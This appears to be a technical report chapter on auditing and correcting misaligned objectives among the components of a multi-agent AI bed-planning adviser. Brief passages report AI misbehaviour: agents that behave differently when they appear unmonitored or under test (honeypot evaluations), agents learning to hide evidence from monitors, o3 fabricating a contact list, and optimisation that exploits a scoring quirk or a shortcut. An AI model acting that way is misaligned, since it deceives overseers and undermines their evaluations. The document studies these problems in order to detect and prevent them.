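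The auditor should count crashes and unreadable outputs separately, because a missing recommendation gives no evidence about bias. *MASLab* (2025) found that formatting errors caused 57% of one multi-agent system's failures on a set of mathematics problems. For written advice, the graders should not know which version produced a report, and at least two people should rate the same sample so that the auditor can see how far they agree.

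The hospital should repeat the whole test whenever a supplier changes a model, because the change from Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 affected the gap very differently across tasks.

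## Finding the component that caused the distortion

In the comparison of three versions of the hospital's adviser, 4 of its 7 excess beds were attributable to the components' objectives. But the comparison changed every objective at once, so it could not show which component was responsible. To find out, an auditor has to change one component, rerun the same cases and check whether the recommendation changes.

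Reading the transcripts is quicker but can mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a reader cannot distinguish what caused a failure from what merely occurred alongside it. In the collection of attacks on AI agents they examined, responses from outside services carried 84.9% of the successful attacks. The same route carried the attack in 84.6% of the tasks they could classify, so its share of the successes is little evidence that it caused them. Similarly, the hospital's forecaster will appear in every bad recommendation because it takes part in every recommendation.

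### Recording each run

The auditor needs a full record of a case before she can rerun it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, suggests logging every agent's actions, messages, intermediate outputs and context. Each running copy of a model should have its own ID, since two copies of one model can behave differently. The report also suggests logging what an agent inferred from a message. To rerun the case, the auditor will also need the input data, prompts, settings and model versions.

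The record should show where each claim began. Reid and colleagues describe an incident in AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a chat and a file system. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts and asked Claude Sonnet to look it up. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it. An auditor who treated the file as the origin of the claim would have blamed Claude Sonnet instead of o3.

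### Replacing one component

A neutral version of a component does the same job but serves the manager's objective. Ideally it is the same model trained on a different reward, but few buyers can obtain that. A general-purpose model with a neutral prompt is easier to find, but it may forecast better or worse than the original. The test would then mix the effects of skill and bias. In a constructed case, the auditor can avoid this problem by writing the neutral report herself.

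Suppose she replaces each component in turn and gets these averages.

| Version of the system | Average recommendation |
|---|---|
| As built | 62 |
| Neutral forecaster | 56 |
| Neutral cost component | 65 |
| Neutral report writer | 61 |
| All three neutral | 58 |

The forecaster adds 6 beds, the report writer adds 1 and the cost component removes 3, which accounts for the 4 excess beds. The forecaster's effect is larger than the whole system's because the cost component offsets part of it.

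If time is short, she should probably start with the earliest component. In a study by Barrak that Reid and colleagues cite, a flawed plan at the first step of a three-stage system was the best single predictor of failure. Later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

She can also keep every component and change only what one of them receives. Pakhomov and Nijkamp list four such changes, which the hospital could use as follows.

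| Change | Example | What a different recommendation would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the history | Change the forecaster's 67 to the correct 55 | The forecaster's report contributes to the distortion |
| Change the source | Label the same forecast as the trend model's | The report writer gives weight to who made the forecast |
| Insert a placebo | Replace the forecast with equally long text that has no useful content | The report's content matters |
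| Inject an error | Add 10 beds to an accurate forecast | Later components pass errors on |

Attributing a claim to a different source can greatly change how often a model corrects it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment in which Chen and colleagues took wrong claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. The rate at which the model explicitly corrected them rose by 23 to 93 percentage points.

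A rerun can unintentionally differ from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 intermediate states of a test environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, then restored them and continued. The saved states omitted the position of the random-number generator. As a result, the continuation differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states with a 5% failure rate, and in 20 with a 20% rate. Five restored copies of each state always agreed with one another, so comparing the copies would not have exposed the problem. When the experimenters also restored the generator's position, every run matched the original. The test did not involve a language model, and the differences never changed the final grade, so the results do not show how much such differences would alter an adviser's recommendation.

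Exact replay may not be possible for models that run on a supplier's servers. The auditor should then rerun the unmodified system many times and compare the average with the original records. If the live system averaged 62 beds and the unmodified rerun averages 59, the difference comes from something the auditor didn't change, such as a new model version or different search results.

### Reversing an objective

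A reversal test gives a component the opposite objective. Swapping the cost component's penalties for idle and missing beds moves its optimal number of beds from 8 below the middle of the forecast range to 8 above. If the effect on the advice is symmetrical, the recommendation should rise by about 6 beds, twice as much as with a neutral prompt. Detecting a shift twice as large takes a quarter as many cases.

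The neutral version is still worth running. If the advice is the same under the original and neutral prompts and changes only under the reversed one, the component responds to the reversed instruction, but the original instruction did not cause the distortion. The test is less reliable for the forecaster, whose bias comes from training, so an unchanged recommendation would not rule it out as the cause.

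Reid and colleagues describe a similar design, called a honeypot evaluation, in which the tester changes one statement in the prompt and keeps everything else the same. The statement might be that the agent is being evaluated or that no monitoring is active. The auditor should also run this check, because a component that behaves differently when it appears to be under test could pass every other test.

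To plan a reversal test, let δ be the smallest shift she wants to detect and σ the standard deviation of the recommendations. With separate cases for the original and reversed versions, each version, or arm, needs

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ²

cases. The figure 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real shift of size δ. For a shift of 0.05, or 5 beds, and a standard deviation of 0.2, n is about 250 per arm, or 500 cases in all.

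Most of that variation may come from the cases, since some weeks simply need more beds than others. If both versions answer the same cases, the auditor can subtract one recommendation from the other within each case, and the differences between weeks cancel. Let ρ be the correlation between the two versions' recommendations across cases. The number of cases is then

n = 2(1 − ρ)(1.96 + 0.84)²σ²/δ².

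Running each case once with each version, she needs about 50 cases if the correlation is 0.8 and about 125 if it is 0.5. She can estimate the correlation from a small pilot. The reduction in cases is smaller if the reversal moves the advice by different amounts in different weeks, because that variation doesn't cancel when the two versions are compared.

Testing several components also raises the chance of a false alarm. If she tests five components that didn't cause the distortion at the 5% level, and the tests are independent, she has about a 23% chance of wrongly blaming at least one. Using a 1% level for each test lowers that chance to about 5% but raises the number of cases she needs from 50 to about 75.

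### Measuring what survives each step

Replacement and reversal tests measure how far a component shifts the advice, so they can miss one that makes the advice less informative without changing its average.

To find such a component, the auditor can build cases with known answers and estimate the number of beds patients need from each message in the chain. Suppose the answers are spread evenly between 0 and 100, so always guessing 50 gives a typical error of 29 beds. Her typical error is about 3 beds when she uses the forecaster's reports, corrected for their average bias, and about 15 when she uses the report writer's page. Dividing each error by 29, squaring the result and subtracting it from 1 gives the share of the variation that each message explains, which is 99% for the forecaster and 73% for the report writer. The forecaster exaggerates but keeps nearly all the information, while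 the report writer loses about a quarter of it.

These shares should not rise from one step to the next unless a component has a new source of information. If they rise without one, she has probably misread the earlier messages, as the first decoder in *Truthful AI Advisors* did when models changed the format of their reports.

### Dividing responsibility when components interact

The replacement effects in the first table added up, but they need not. Suppose that in the busiest weeks the report writer leaves out the cost component's objections whenever the forecast is high. This example uses a neutral cost component throughout, to limit the comparison to two components, the forecaster (A) and the report writer (B).

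| Components running as built | Shift in the recommendation |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| A only | 0.12 |
| B only | 0.02 |
| A and B | 0.20 |

Replacing A in the full system removes 0.18 of the distortion and replacing B removes 0.08, which together exceed the whole distortion. Putting A into the neutral system adds 0.12 and putting B in adds 0.02, which together fall short of it. An auditor who ran only one of these sets of tests could overstate or understate both components' effects.

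The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result, averages what each component adds over all the orders in which the components could join the system. A adds 0.12 to the distortion if it joins first and 0.18 if it joins after B, so its share is 0.15. B adds 0.02 if it joins first and 0.08 if it joins after A, so its share is 0.05. The shares add up to the total distortion of 0.20. Of that total, 0.06 arises only when A and B run together, and the method assigns half of it to each.

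For n components, let v(S) be the shift when the components in group S run as built and the others are neutral. Component i's share is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every group S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in it. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly that group comes before i.

The full calculation requires running every combination of original and neutral components, or 2ⁿ versions of the system for n components. Three components require 8 versions and ten require 1,024, which comes to 256,000 runs if each version is tested on 250 cases. A faster method draws one random order for each case and switches the components from neutral to original in that order. With ten components, this takes 11 runs per case, or 2,750 in all, but the estimates are less precise. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes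 an open-source tool for tracing agents' failures that includes a Shapley estimator for interactions. It cites earlier work by Castro, Gómez and Tejada on calculating the Shapley value by sampling.

A component's Shapley share does not predict how much distortion replacing that component would remove. The forecaster's share is 0.15, but replacing the forecaster alone would remove 0.18. With two or three components, the full table of versions is more useful to the manager than the shares. Reid and colleagues think that when harm emerges from many individually reasonable actions, one can attribute it only to the participating agents together. The Shapley value still gives each agent a number in such a case, but it does so by splitting the joint effect evenly, which is a convention rather than a test result.

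### Automated attribution

These experiments take many runs, so researchers have tried to train or prompt models to identify the component responsible from a transcript. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Who&When dataset, which contains 184 failures by 127 multi-agent systems to answer practical questions correctly. Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success. They spent 84 hours on the labels, and each was unsure about 15 to 30% of their own.

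They then gave GPT-4o the same task. It named the right agent 53.5% of the time when given the whole transcript at once. It found the right step more often when it read the transcript one step at a time, but still only 14.2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored about 21% for the agent and 12% for the step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that naming the agent is easier because one agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent.

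In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced more than 2,000 labelled examples without human annotators. For a failed run, a model with access to the right answer corrected one step at a time, and the system reran from that step until a correction led to success. For a successful run, they corrupted a step and kept the example if the run then failed. They then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on these examples. In one case, a system misreported which region had the highest sales. Before this training, the model identified a coding error at step 6 as the cause. The trained version traced the mistake to step 2, where an agent had retrieved a file with the wrong date.

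| Method | Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | Who&When | 21% | 12% |
| GPT-4o, best method for each column | Who&When | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| AgenTracer's trained model | Who&When | 67% | 30% |
| ASCon | Its own test of code, mathematics and agentic tasks | 81.6% | 63.9% |

The Who&When figures average results with and without access to the right answer, across systems designed by an algorithm and one built by hand. *ASCon* (2026) has the highest scores here, but on a different test, so they do not show how much better it is than AgenTracer's model. *StepFinder* (2026) reports finding the step more often than the strongest language-model method on Who&When, 9.5% more often for the algorithm-designed systems and over 200% more often for the hand-built one. It also ranks the likely steps, which gives a person a short list to check.

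Other recent work concerns the labels. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, the makers of Who&When Pro produced its 12,326 labels by replaying the start of a run and injecting one error. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) presents another benchmark, which also reports how often a method's answer falls within a fixed number of steps of the right one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) disputes that each failure has a single cause. Its benchmark keeps several annotators' answers and reasons.

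These scores don't measure how well a method would find the source of slanted advice. The datasets contain failures, such as wrong answers to questions. A slanted recommendation of 62 beds can have accurate citations, sensible reasoning, and no step that looks like a mistake. Searching for a decisive step also suits this problem poorly, because correcting the forecaster might move the advice from 62 beds to 56 without turning a failure into a success.

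Some methods could miss a consistent bias. *Causal Agent Replay* can rerun one step with the same model and measure how much the range of outcomes shifts. This works for a one-off error, but a forecaster that always adds 12 beds will add 12 again. To detect that bias, the auditor has to replace the forecaster or correct its message.

Zhang and colleagues found that their three methods were often wrong about single failures, but all three identified the agent that caused the most failures in the hand-built system. A distortion is also a pattern over many cases, so automated attribution may help an auditor decide which component to test first. It will not help if the judging model makes the same mistake every time, such as always attributing failures to the component that writes the most.

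### What messages and stated reasoning reveal

Messages can show that a number changed or a finding disappeared between two components, but they are weaker evidence of why it happened. If the report writer drops a warning about postponed operations, it may have done so to win the manager's acceptance, to save space, or because it misread the warning.

Many models also write out reasoning before they answer. Reid and colleagues note that this text may not match the strategy a model acts on, but they still consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions. For some tasks, a model can't reach the answer without writing certain steps down. But a forecaster might not need to write anything about its penalties if training has already built the extra beds into its estimates.

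The auditor can treat a statement in the reasoning as a hypothesis and test it. Suppose the report writer mentions in its reasoning that the manager rejected large requests last month. The auditor can remove those past decisions from the report writer's input and rerun the cases. If the recommendation rises, the past decisions were influencing the advice. If it stays the same, they probably had little effect.

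She should keep the results of such checks out of the training reward, and the hospital's contract could require suppliers to do so. Reid and colleagues advise against rewarding agents according to what monitors find in their messages, because the agents may then learn to hide the evidence.

### Official testing advice

The Australian report, dated 10 August 2026, offers a range of controls for each organisation to choose from. On evaluation, it mainly advises testing the whole system as well as each agent. Reid and colleagues suggest starting in a closed environment with few agents and limited actions, then making the tests gradually more realistic.

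They also suggest injecting faults, such as missing agents, corrupted outputs, late responses and contradictory results, where agents exchange messages or use tools and memory. The tester then measures whether the system stops the fault from spreading, amplifies it or recovers from it. A biased but well-written report would be another useful fault to inject, since a check for corrupted data would not catch it. They call for repeated runs because the same starting point can lead to different outcomes, but acknowledge that the cost can become prohibitive as the number of agents grows.

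The people who investigate failures need testing too. Reid and colleagues propose giving reviewers a sample of completed runs and asking them to reconstruct what happened, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The hospital could include runs in which the auditor has planted a bias, and measure how often the reviewers trace the bias to the right component.

### When a component cannot be replaced or inspected

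A supplier may refuse to reveal its model or provide a neutral version. If the hospital controls the messages between components, the auditor can still replace the supplier's report with one she has written. She can also keep the supplier's component and make all the others neutral. In the busy weeks, these two tests on the forecaster would give her the 0.02 and 0.12 in the table of shifts, without access to the forecaster itself.

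If she can't access any of the adviser's components, she can change only the cases she gives it. Suppose the supplier also rents out beds. She could write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the supplier or a competitor would provide the extra beds. If the system recommends more beds when the supplier would earn the rent, its advice depends on the supplier's interests. Equal recommendations would not rule out a bias, because a forecaster that learned to avoid shortages would lead the system to recommend extra beds whoever owned them.

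Contracts can provide some of the missing access. Reid and colleagues discuss testing agents jointly in a shared environment and having each organisation sign the logs for its own agents. A signature commits the organisation to its account of what happened but does not prove the account is true. Where joint testing is impossible, they suggest simulating a range of plausible outside agents, though the results depend on the tester's assumptions about how those agents work.

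The framework also distinguishes an outside organisation's agent from one that a vendor runs on the deploying organisation's behalf. The organisation and the vendor deploy the second kind jointly, and it remains under the organisation's authority, so the hospital cannot treat a hosted forecaster as somebody else's responsibility. If the hospital's tests can trace the distortion only to a sealed group of components, the auditor should attribute it to the group and record that nobody has established which component caused it.

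## Correcting the components' objectives, and what to do when that is impossible

If the tests show that the forecaster causes most of the excess beds, the simplest remedy is to change its penalties. If it lost as many points for an idle bed as for a missing one, it would score highest by forecasting the middle of the likely range, which is also the best forecast for the manager. The supplier would have to retrain the forecaster, whereas the finance office could correct the cost component by rewriting its prompt.

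The report writer is harder to correct because its output is text rather than a number. The value of a clearer sentence about postponed operations depends on what the manager does after reading it, so nobody can assign it points in advance. A developer also can't train the whole adviser at once with the usual method, which adjusts every part together by following gradients. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that this method doesn't work for systems of mixed parts because they are not differentiable. It lists several substitutes, including local rewards that match the performance of the whole system.

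### Learning a local reward from the final result

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *OPTIMAS*, define local-global alignment formally. Let R be the global reward, a score for the system's final output, and let r(x, y) be one component's local reward for producing y when it receives x. The local reward is aligned if, for every case and any two outputs y and y′,

r(x, y) ≥ r(x, y′) implies E[R | y] ≥ E[R | y′].

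Here E[R | y] is the average global reward when the component produces y and the later components finish the work. Only the ranking matters, so the local reward can use any scale. If the later components pass numbers on unchanged, the forecaster's current reward fails this test, because it favours a forecast 12 beds too high over an accurate one.

Their method, Optimas, learns an aligned reward for each component from comparisons:

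1. Run the system up to the component and save everything produced so far.
2. Have the component produce two different outputs.
3. Run the rest of the system from each output and average the final scores.
4. Label the output with the higher average y⁺ and the other y⁻.
5. Train a reward model to score y⁺ above y⁻.

The training loss for each pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ). The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal and approaches zero as the better output's reward rises further above the other's. Optimas then adjusts one component at a time to increase that component's learned reward, by rewriting its prompt, retraining it, or trying other models and settings. It keeps a change only if the whole system scores better on a small validation set. After each accepted change, it collects new comparisons and updates the rewards.

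The updates are necessary because alignment depends on the other components. Suppose the report writer subtracts 12 beds from every forecast. When patients need 55 beds, a forecast of 67 leads the manager to open the right number. An aligned reward therefore teaches the forecaster to exaggerate. If the hospital later corrects the report writer, the same reward leads to 12 beds too many. An aligned reward favours whatever report leads to a good decision, even if that report is untrue. A hospital that wants truthful reports should therefore correct the components closest to the manager first.

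Wu and colleagues tested Optimas on five systems. All scores in the table are percentages, although the measures differ between tasks.

| Task | Before optimisation | With Optimas | Best other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending Amazon products | 21.2 | 24.2 | 21.9 |
| Answering medical research questions (PubMedQA) | 57.5 | 69.1 | 67.9 |
| Searching biomedical records (STaRK-Prime) | 40.7 | 50.5 | 41.4 |
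| Answering questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 33.8 | 50.5 | 44.9 |
| Writing code (BigCodeBench) | 36.7 | 38.9 | 36.7 |

The Optimas paper reports an average relative improvement of 11.92% over the best baseline, but for two tasks the calculation does not use the highest competing score. For the product task, it compares Optimas with the unoptimised system, although another baseline scored slightly higher. For the coding task, it leaves out the unoptimised system, which scored higher than the other baselines. Using the highest competing score for every task gives an average improvement of about 10.6%. Some of the test sets were also small. Compared with the unoptimised system, Optimas made about three more correct recommendations out of 99 and solved fewer than two more coding tasks out of 70.

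The learned rewards ranked pairs of outputs in the same order as the final results 78% of the time on average, from 65% on the medical questions to 91% on code. GPT-4o, given 20 examples and asked to score the same outputs, ranked pairs correctly 49.5% of the time, no better than chance. A developer may therefore learn very little by asking a general-purpose model which draft would help the manager more. In separate tests, rewards with higher ranking accuracy usually led to better final results.

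The convergence theorem for Optimas shows only that the method reaches a component-wise maximum, where changing any single component cannot improve the result. The theorem's conditions include a unique best setting for each component given the others. Changing two components together might still improve the result. For example, the forecaster may send a single number that the report writer copies. The manager would be better off with a range and an explanation of it, but the current report writer would mishandle a range, and one designed to explain ranges would have none to explain until the forecaster changed too. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not guarantee the best overall system.

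*Joint Workflow and Prompt Optimization for User Behavior Simulation* (Nipun et al., 2026) reports a similar result in a simulation of people's decisions to wear masks. It compares a joint method, which changes a system's workflow and prompts at the same time, with a staged method, which chooses the workflow first and then improves the prompts. The joint method's typical error was 0.022 and hardly varied between runs. The staged method's error varied by 0.17, because the method chose a poor workflow early in some runs and later changes to the prompts made the results worse.

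Other methods replace learned rewards with written feedback passed backwards through the system. *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026) finds that such feedback becomes unreliable in long chains and that local updates work better, with larger gains in deeper systems. *OptiMAS* (2026), a different method from Optimas, uses a language model to analyse the records of whole runs and processes 1.4 to 3.2 million tokens per round of changes.

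### Rewarding the difference a component makes

An older approach calculates an aligned reward directly. In *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives* and other work on large groups of learning agents, David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed payoffs that compare what happened with what would have happened without one agent's contribution. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls one version the "wonderful life utility", because it resembles the change in the world's utility if the agent had never existed. Most later work calls these payoffs difference rewards.

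Let G be the global result. Component i's difference reward is

Dᵢ = G(all reports) − G(all reports, with i's replaced by a fixed default).

The second term doesn't depend on what component i reports, so any change in its report changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. The component therefore can't gain by making the result worse. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* calls a system with this property "factored".

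Suppose patients need 50 beds, and the manager opens the mean of the forecaster's report and the other component's report, which is 50. The forecaster scores highest if the manager opens 62 beds. With a default report of 50, the forecaster's rewards are as follows.

| Forecaster's report | Beds opened | Forecaster's own reward | Global result | Difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | −0.0144 | 0 | 0 |
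| 62 | 56 | −0.0036 | −0.0036 | −0.0036 |
| 74 | 62 | 0 | −0.0144 | −0.0144 |

The forecaster gains under its own reward when it raises its report from 50 to 62, and gains again when it raises it to 74, but it loses under the difference reward each time.

The last two columns are identical because the default is correct and the other component made no mistake. In that case the hospital could just as well reward every component with the global result. But if the other component reports 70 and the forecaster correctly reports 50, the manager opens 60 and the global result is −0.01, so a shared reward penalises the forecaster for the other component's error. The difference reward is zero, because replacing the forecaster's 50 with the default of 50 changes nothing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* notes that agents often have trouble learning from shared team rewards. With ten components,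 each would have to detect the effect of its own report among the effects of nine others.

The default must not depend on the component. If the hospital used the forecaster's average report over the past month as the default, a forecaster that learned over many weeks could report badly for a while and then collect a reward for improving on those reports. A fixed number or a figure from the trend model avoids this.

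### Difference rewards for language models

*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adapts this idea to teams that exchange text. One model writes out its reasoning, and a second reads it and answers a mathematics question. The first model's reward depends on how much better the pair does than the second model does alone. If the second model would have answered correctly anyway, the first earns no credit.

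In the main comparison, all four models tested scored 1 to 2.2 percentage points higher with this method than with a shared reward on MATH500, a standard set of math problems. Results elsewhere were mixed. On the smaller AMC23 set, one model scored 15 points higher with the method and another scored 12.5 points lower. Li and colleagues did not adjust for the extra computation the method used.

Removing a message gives the next model an input it would never normally receive. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proves that this can shift all of a component's estimated credits at that point by the same amount, and that running more trials doesn't reduce the shift. The component's possible messages are still ranked correctly, but comparisons between components can mislead. The paper's method, C3, replaces the message with others that the same component might have written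 and runs the rest of the system to the end. An auditor does much the same when she replaces one report and reruns a case, so the records she needs for finding a fault can also be used for training.

C3's rankings on a two-agent chain, using four runs per alternative, had a correlation of 0.69 with a reference based on 16 separate runs. Two such references had a correlation of only 0.73 with each other. A model trained to predict the value of each message without running the alternatives had a correlation of 0.29 with the reference. Teams trained with C3 scored 82.8% on MATH500, compared with 74.5% for the better of two other methods.

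C3 was much less reliable for the opening message in longer chains. When Chen and colleagues split the runs in half and compared how each half ranked the alternative first messages, the correlation was 0.64 for two agents, 0.15 for five and 0.01 for ten. Most of the decline occurred because different first messages in the ten-agent chain led to nearly the same final result. The hospital's chain is short enough that the method could plausibly work, provided the system records everything each component reads.

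Few researchers have tried this so far. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of ways to assign credit when training language models, counted only 6 papers on multi-agent systems among 69. Another survey, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found only one entry in its collection, an earlier version of C3, that valued individual messages by changing or removing them.

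Changing a reward helps only if the model responds to it. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested this with a game in which an agent can pay a cost k to discover a danger that threatens another agent's decision. An agent that pays also gives up a local reward of 0.35. If the team then succeeds, the agent receives a share of a bonus worth 1, so it gains only if its share exceeds 0.35 + k, which is 45% when k is 0.10.

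GPT-5.6 Sol followed this boundary closely, never paying when its share was just too small and always paying when it was just large enough. Fable 5 understood the payoffs but still paid in 97.9% of the decisions in which it would lose by doing so. It sometimes gave protecting the other agent as a reason. The hospital should repeat its tests after changing a reward, because some models will respond to the new incentive much more than others.

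### When the advice determines what anyone observes

These methods assume that someone can score the result. For surge beds, a natural score is forecast accuracy, but this is hard to judge if the hospital counts only filled beds. If it opens 60 beds and all of them fill, the count doesn't show whether patients needed 60 or 75. The hospital can solve this by counting every patient who needed a bed, including those it turned away. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) shows how to score a recommendation against an outside measure like this one, whether or not the principal follows the advice.

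No such count exists when the outcome depends on which action the manager takes. Suppose she can open the surge ward or transfer patients to a distant hospital. If she opens the ward, there is a 70% chance that every patient gets a bed within four hours. If she transfers patients, some will certainly wait longer than that. Only the result of the option she chooses will ever be known.

The Brier score is a standard way to reward honest probabilities. One form is 2p − Σq², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred and the sum covers the probabilities q of all outcomes. An honest forecast for the ward scores 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 on average. An honest forecast for the transfers scores 1, because the bad outcome is certain. A component rewarded with this score for predicting the result of the action it recommends will therefore recommend the transfers. Oesterheld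 and Conitzer use a similar example in *Decision Scoring Rules* to show how rewarding accuracy can favour bad actions with predictable outcomes.

Asking for a forecast of every option does not solve the problem. In a decision market, traders bet on what would happen under each option, and the principal uses the market's estimates to choose. She then pays out only on the bets about the option she chose. Suppose the market gives the ward a 60% chance of success and a closer hospital 70%, and one component knows that the ward's chance is really 68%. If it reports only this, the manager chooses the closer hospital and the component earns nothing. If it also pushes the estimate for the closer hospital down to 50%, she opens the ward and pays the component for improving the ward's estimate, and nobody checks its false claim about the closer hospital.

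According to *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric scoring rule removes this kind of problem when the principal always takes the option that looks best. One remedy is to give every option some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes a rule that divides an ordinary score by the probability that the principal would choose that option. If she opens the ward with probability 0.9 and chooses transfers with probability 0.1, she divides a score for the ward by 0.9 and a score for transfers by 0.1. On average, each option then counts equally, so a component can't gain by steering her.

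However, she must sometimes choose the option she believes is worse. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* shows that strict incentives to forecast every action honestly require this kind of randomisation. Few hospitals would accept it for urgent care, though they might for low-stakes choices, such as which of two similar wards to open first.

*Joint Scoring Rules* proposes scoring two or more predictors against each other so that their scores sum to zero. The predictors then have no reason to favour predictable actions, because an outcome they can all forecast gives none of them an advantage. The principal can always choose the action that looks best, without randomising. But the result holds in equilibrium, so, like other schemes based on rivalry, it requires components that respond to each other.

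### Paying with shares in the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer study a simpler arrangement in which a principal follows one expert's recommendation and pays the expert according to the expert's prediction and the outcome. They prove that if the scoring rule never discourages the best recommendation, the recommended action's expected value to the principal is the only thing about its consequences that the expert can have a strict incentive to report accurately. If the principal also paid for accurate estimates of the risk or the range of outcomes, the expert would again have a reason to favour predictable actions.

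Every suitable rule amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. Let y be 1 if every patient gets a bed within four hours and 0 otherwise, and let m be the value of y that the component expects. A simple rule pays

m × y − m²/2.

The component in effect buys m shares for a total price of m²/2, and each share pays y. Each share costs more than the last, so the component keeps buying until the next share costs what it believes a share is worth. For the ward, an honest report of 0.7 earns 0.7 × 0.7 − 0.245 = 0.245 on average, while an exaggerated report of 0.9 earns 0.225. Recommending the transfers earns at most zero. The component therefore does best by recommending the ward and reporting the ward's true chance of success.

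Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that when there are several experts, none should be allowed to sell shares it doesn't own, because an expert that did so would profit if the project failed. The hospital should watch for similar payoffs elsewhere. For example, a reviewer that earns points whenever the recommendation turns out badly has a reason to let bad recommendations through.

A manager who wants a range as well as a recommendation can ask a different component for the range after she has decided. The usual accuracy scores then work, as long as that component can no longer affect her choice.

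Shares alone may not be enough if the component gains from the decision in some other way. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules that compensate for such a stake. In the surge-bed example, the forecaster's reward is −(a − θ − b)². If the hospital also charges it 2b(a − θ), the total is

−(a − θ − b)² − 2b(a − θ) = −(a − θ)² − b².

The forecaster then scores highest when the manager opens exactly as many beds as patients need. With a bias of 0.12, the forecaster is charged 0.0024 for each idle bed and receives the same amount for each missing bed. This adjustment can help where subtracting the bias from the report cannot, because it removes the forecaster's reason to be vague. But it requires a good estimate of the bias. If the hospital sets the charge for a bias of 20 beds, a forecaster with a bias of +12 beds behaves as though its bias were −8 beds.

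### When the global objective is wrong

All these corrections depend on measuring the global objective properly, because an error in the measure can spread to every component. In a mild example from the Optimas experiments, the global reward for a question-answering system was the F1 score, which compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer. The local reward for the component that wrote the answers learned to score short outputs higher, and Optimas then rewrote that component's prompt to limit their length. Wu and colleagues reasonably present this as evidence that people can interpret the learned rewards, but it also shows how a quirk of the final score can become an instruction to one component.

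Suppose the hospital's official measure ignores postponed operations and is therefore highest at 5 beds more than the manager would want. Aligning every component with it gives each a bias of +5. In a week when she should open 55 beds, they all recommend 60. Her loss is 0.0025, about half of the 0.0049 from the original 7 excess beds, so the correction still helps her. But because all the components now share the same error, taking their median can't remove it, and they no longer show the disagreement from which she might have noticed it.

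The training cases can also be misleading even when the measure is right. In Malenfant's game, the option that looked most valuable was always the dangerous one in the original cases, although no agent was told this. Malenfant used a program called GEPA to rewrite the prompt of Muse Spark 1.1 and raise the overall game score. The team's success rate rose from 22.2% to 100%, but the rate at which agents paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. They had learned to avoid the option that looked most valuable. When Malenfant broke the link between value and danger, the success rate fell to 12.5%, and when the least valuable option became the dangerous one, it fell to zero.

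Malenfant proposes a remedy called CREDIT. It trains on pairs of cases that look the same but have different hidden dangers, so a shortcut based on appearances can't give the right answer to both. It also compares each run with one in which the agent did not look for the danger. Prompts trained this way kept the agents looking for information under all three arrangements, although the smaller open models still had trouble using what they found.

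The hospital could write similar pairs. Two weeks might have identical admissions figures, but in one the outbreak behind the figures has ended. Only a system that finds and passes on that fact can advise correctly for both weeks.

It should also keep some measures out of training altogether, such as postponed operations, nurses' overtime and readmissions. If the training score improves while these get worse, the score probably omits something the manager cares about. A validation set scored the same way as the training cases, like the one in Optimas, can't reveal the omission. Leaving the trend model out of training would also preserve one independent estimate.

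Data may be scarce as well. Optimas used the equivalent of about 700 runs of the whole system on average, but the hospital makes only 52 weekly decisions a year. It can replay past weeks many times if it knows how many beds patients needed, but it can't learn from these replays what would have happened to patients the hospital didn't transfer.

### Disclosing a bias

Sometimes the hospital can't change a component's objective, perhaps because the supplier refuses or because nobody knows how the bias arose. The hospital could instead tell the manager about the conflict of interest and let her allow for it, though experiments with human advisers suggest that this can backfire.

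In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) found that people generally did not discount biased advice enough, even when the bias was disclosed. Disclosure could also make the advice more biased, because advisers felt morally licensed to exaggerate and had a strategic reason to do so. Suppose the forecaster adds 12 beds when the manager has not been warned and 20 when she has. If she subtracts only 5 after the warning, she opens 15 beds too many instead of 12.

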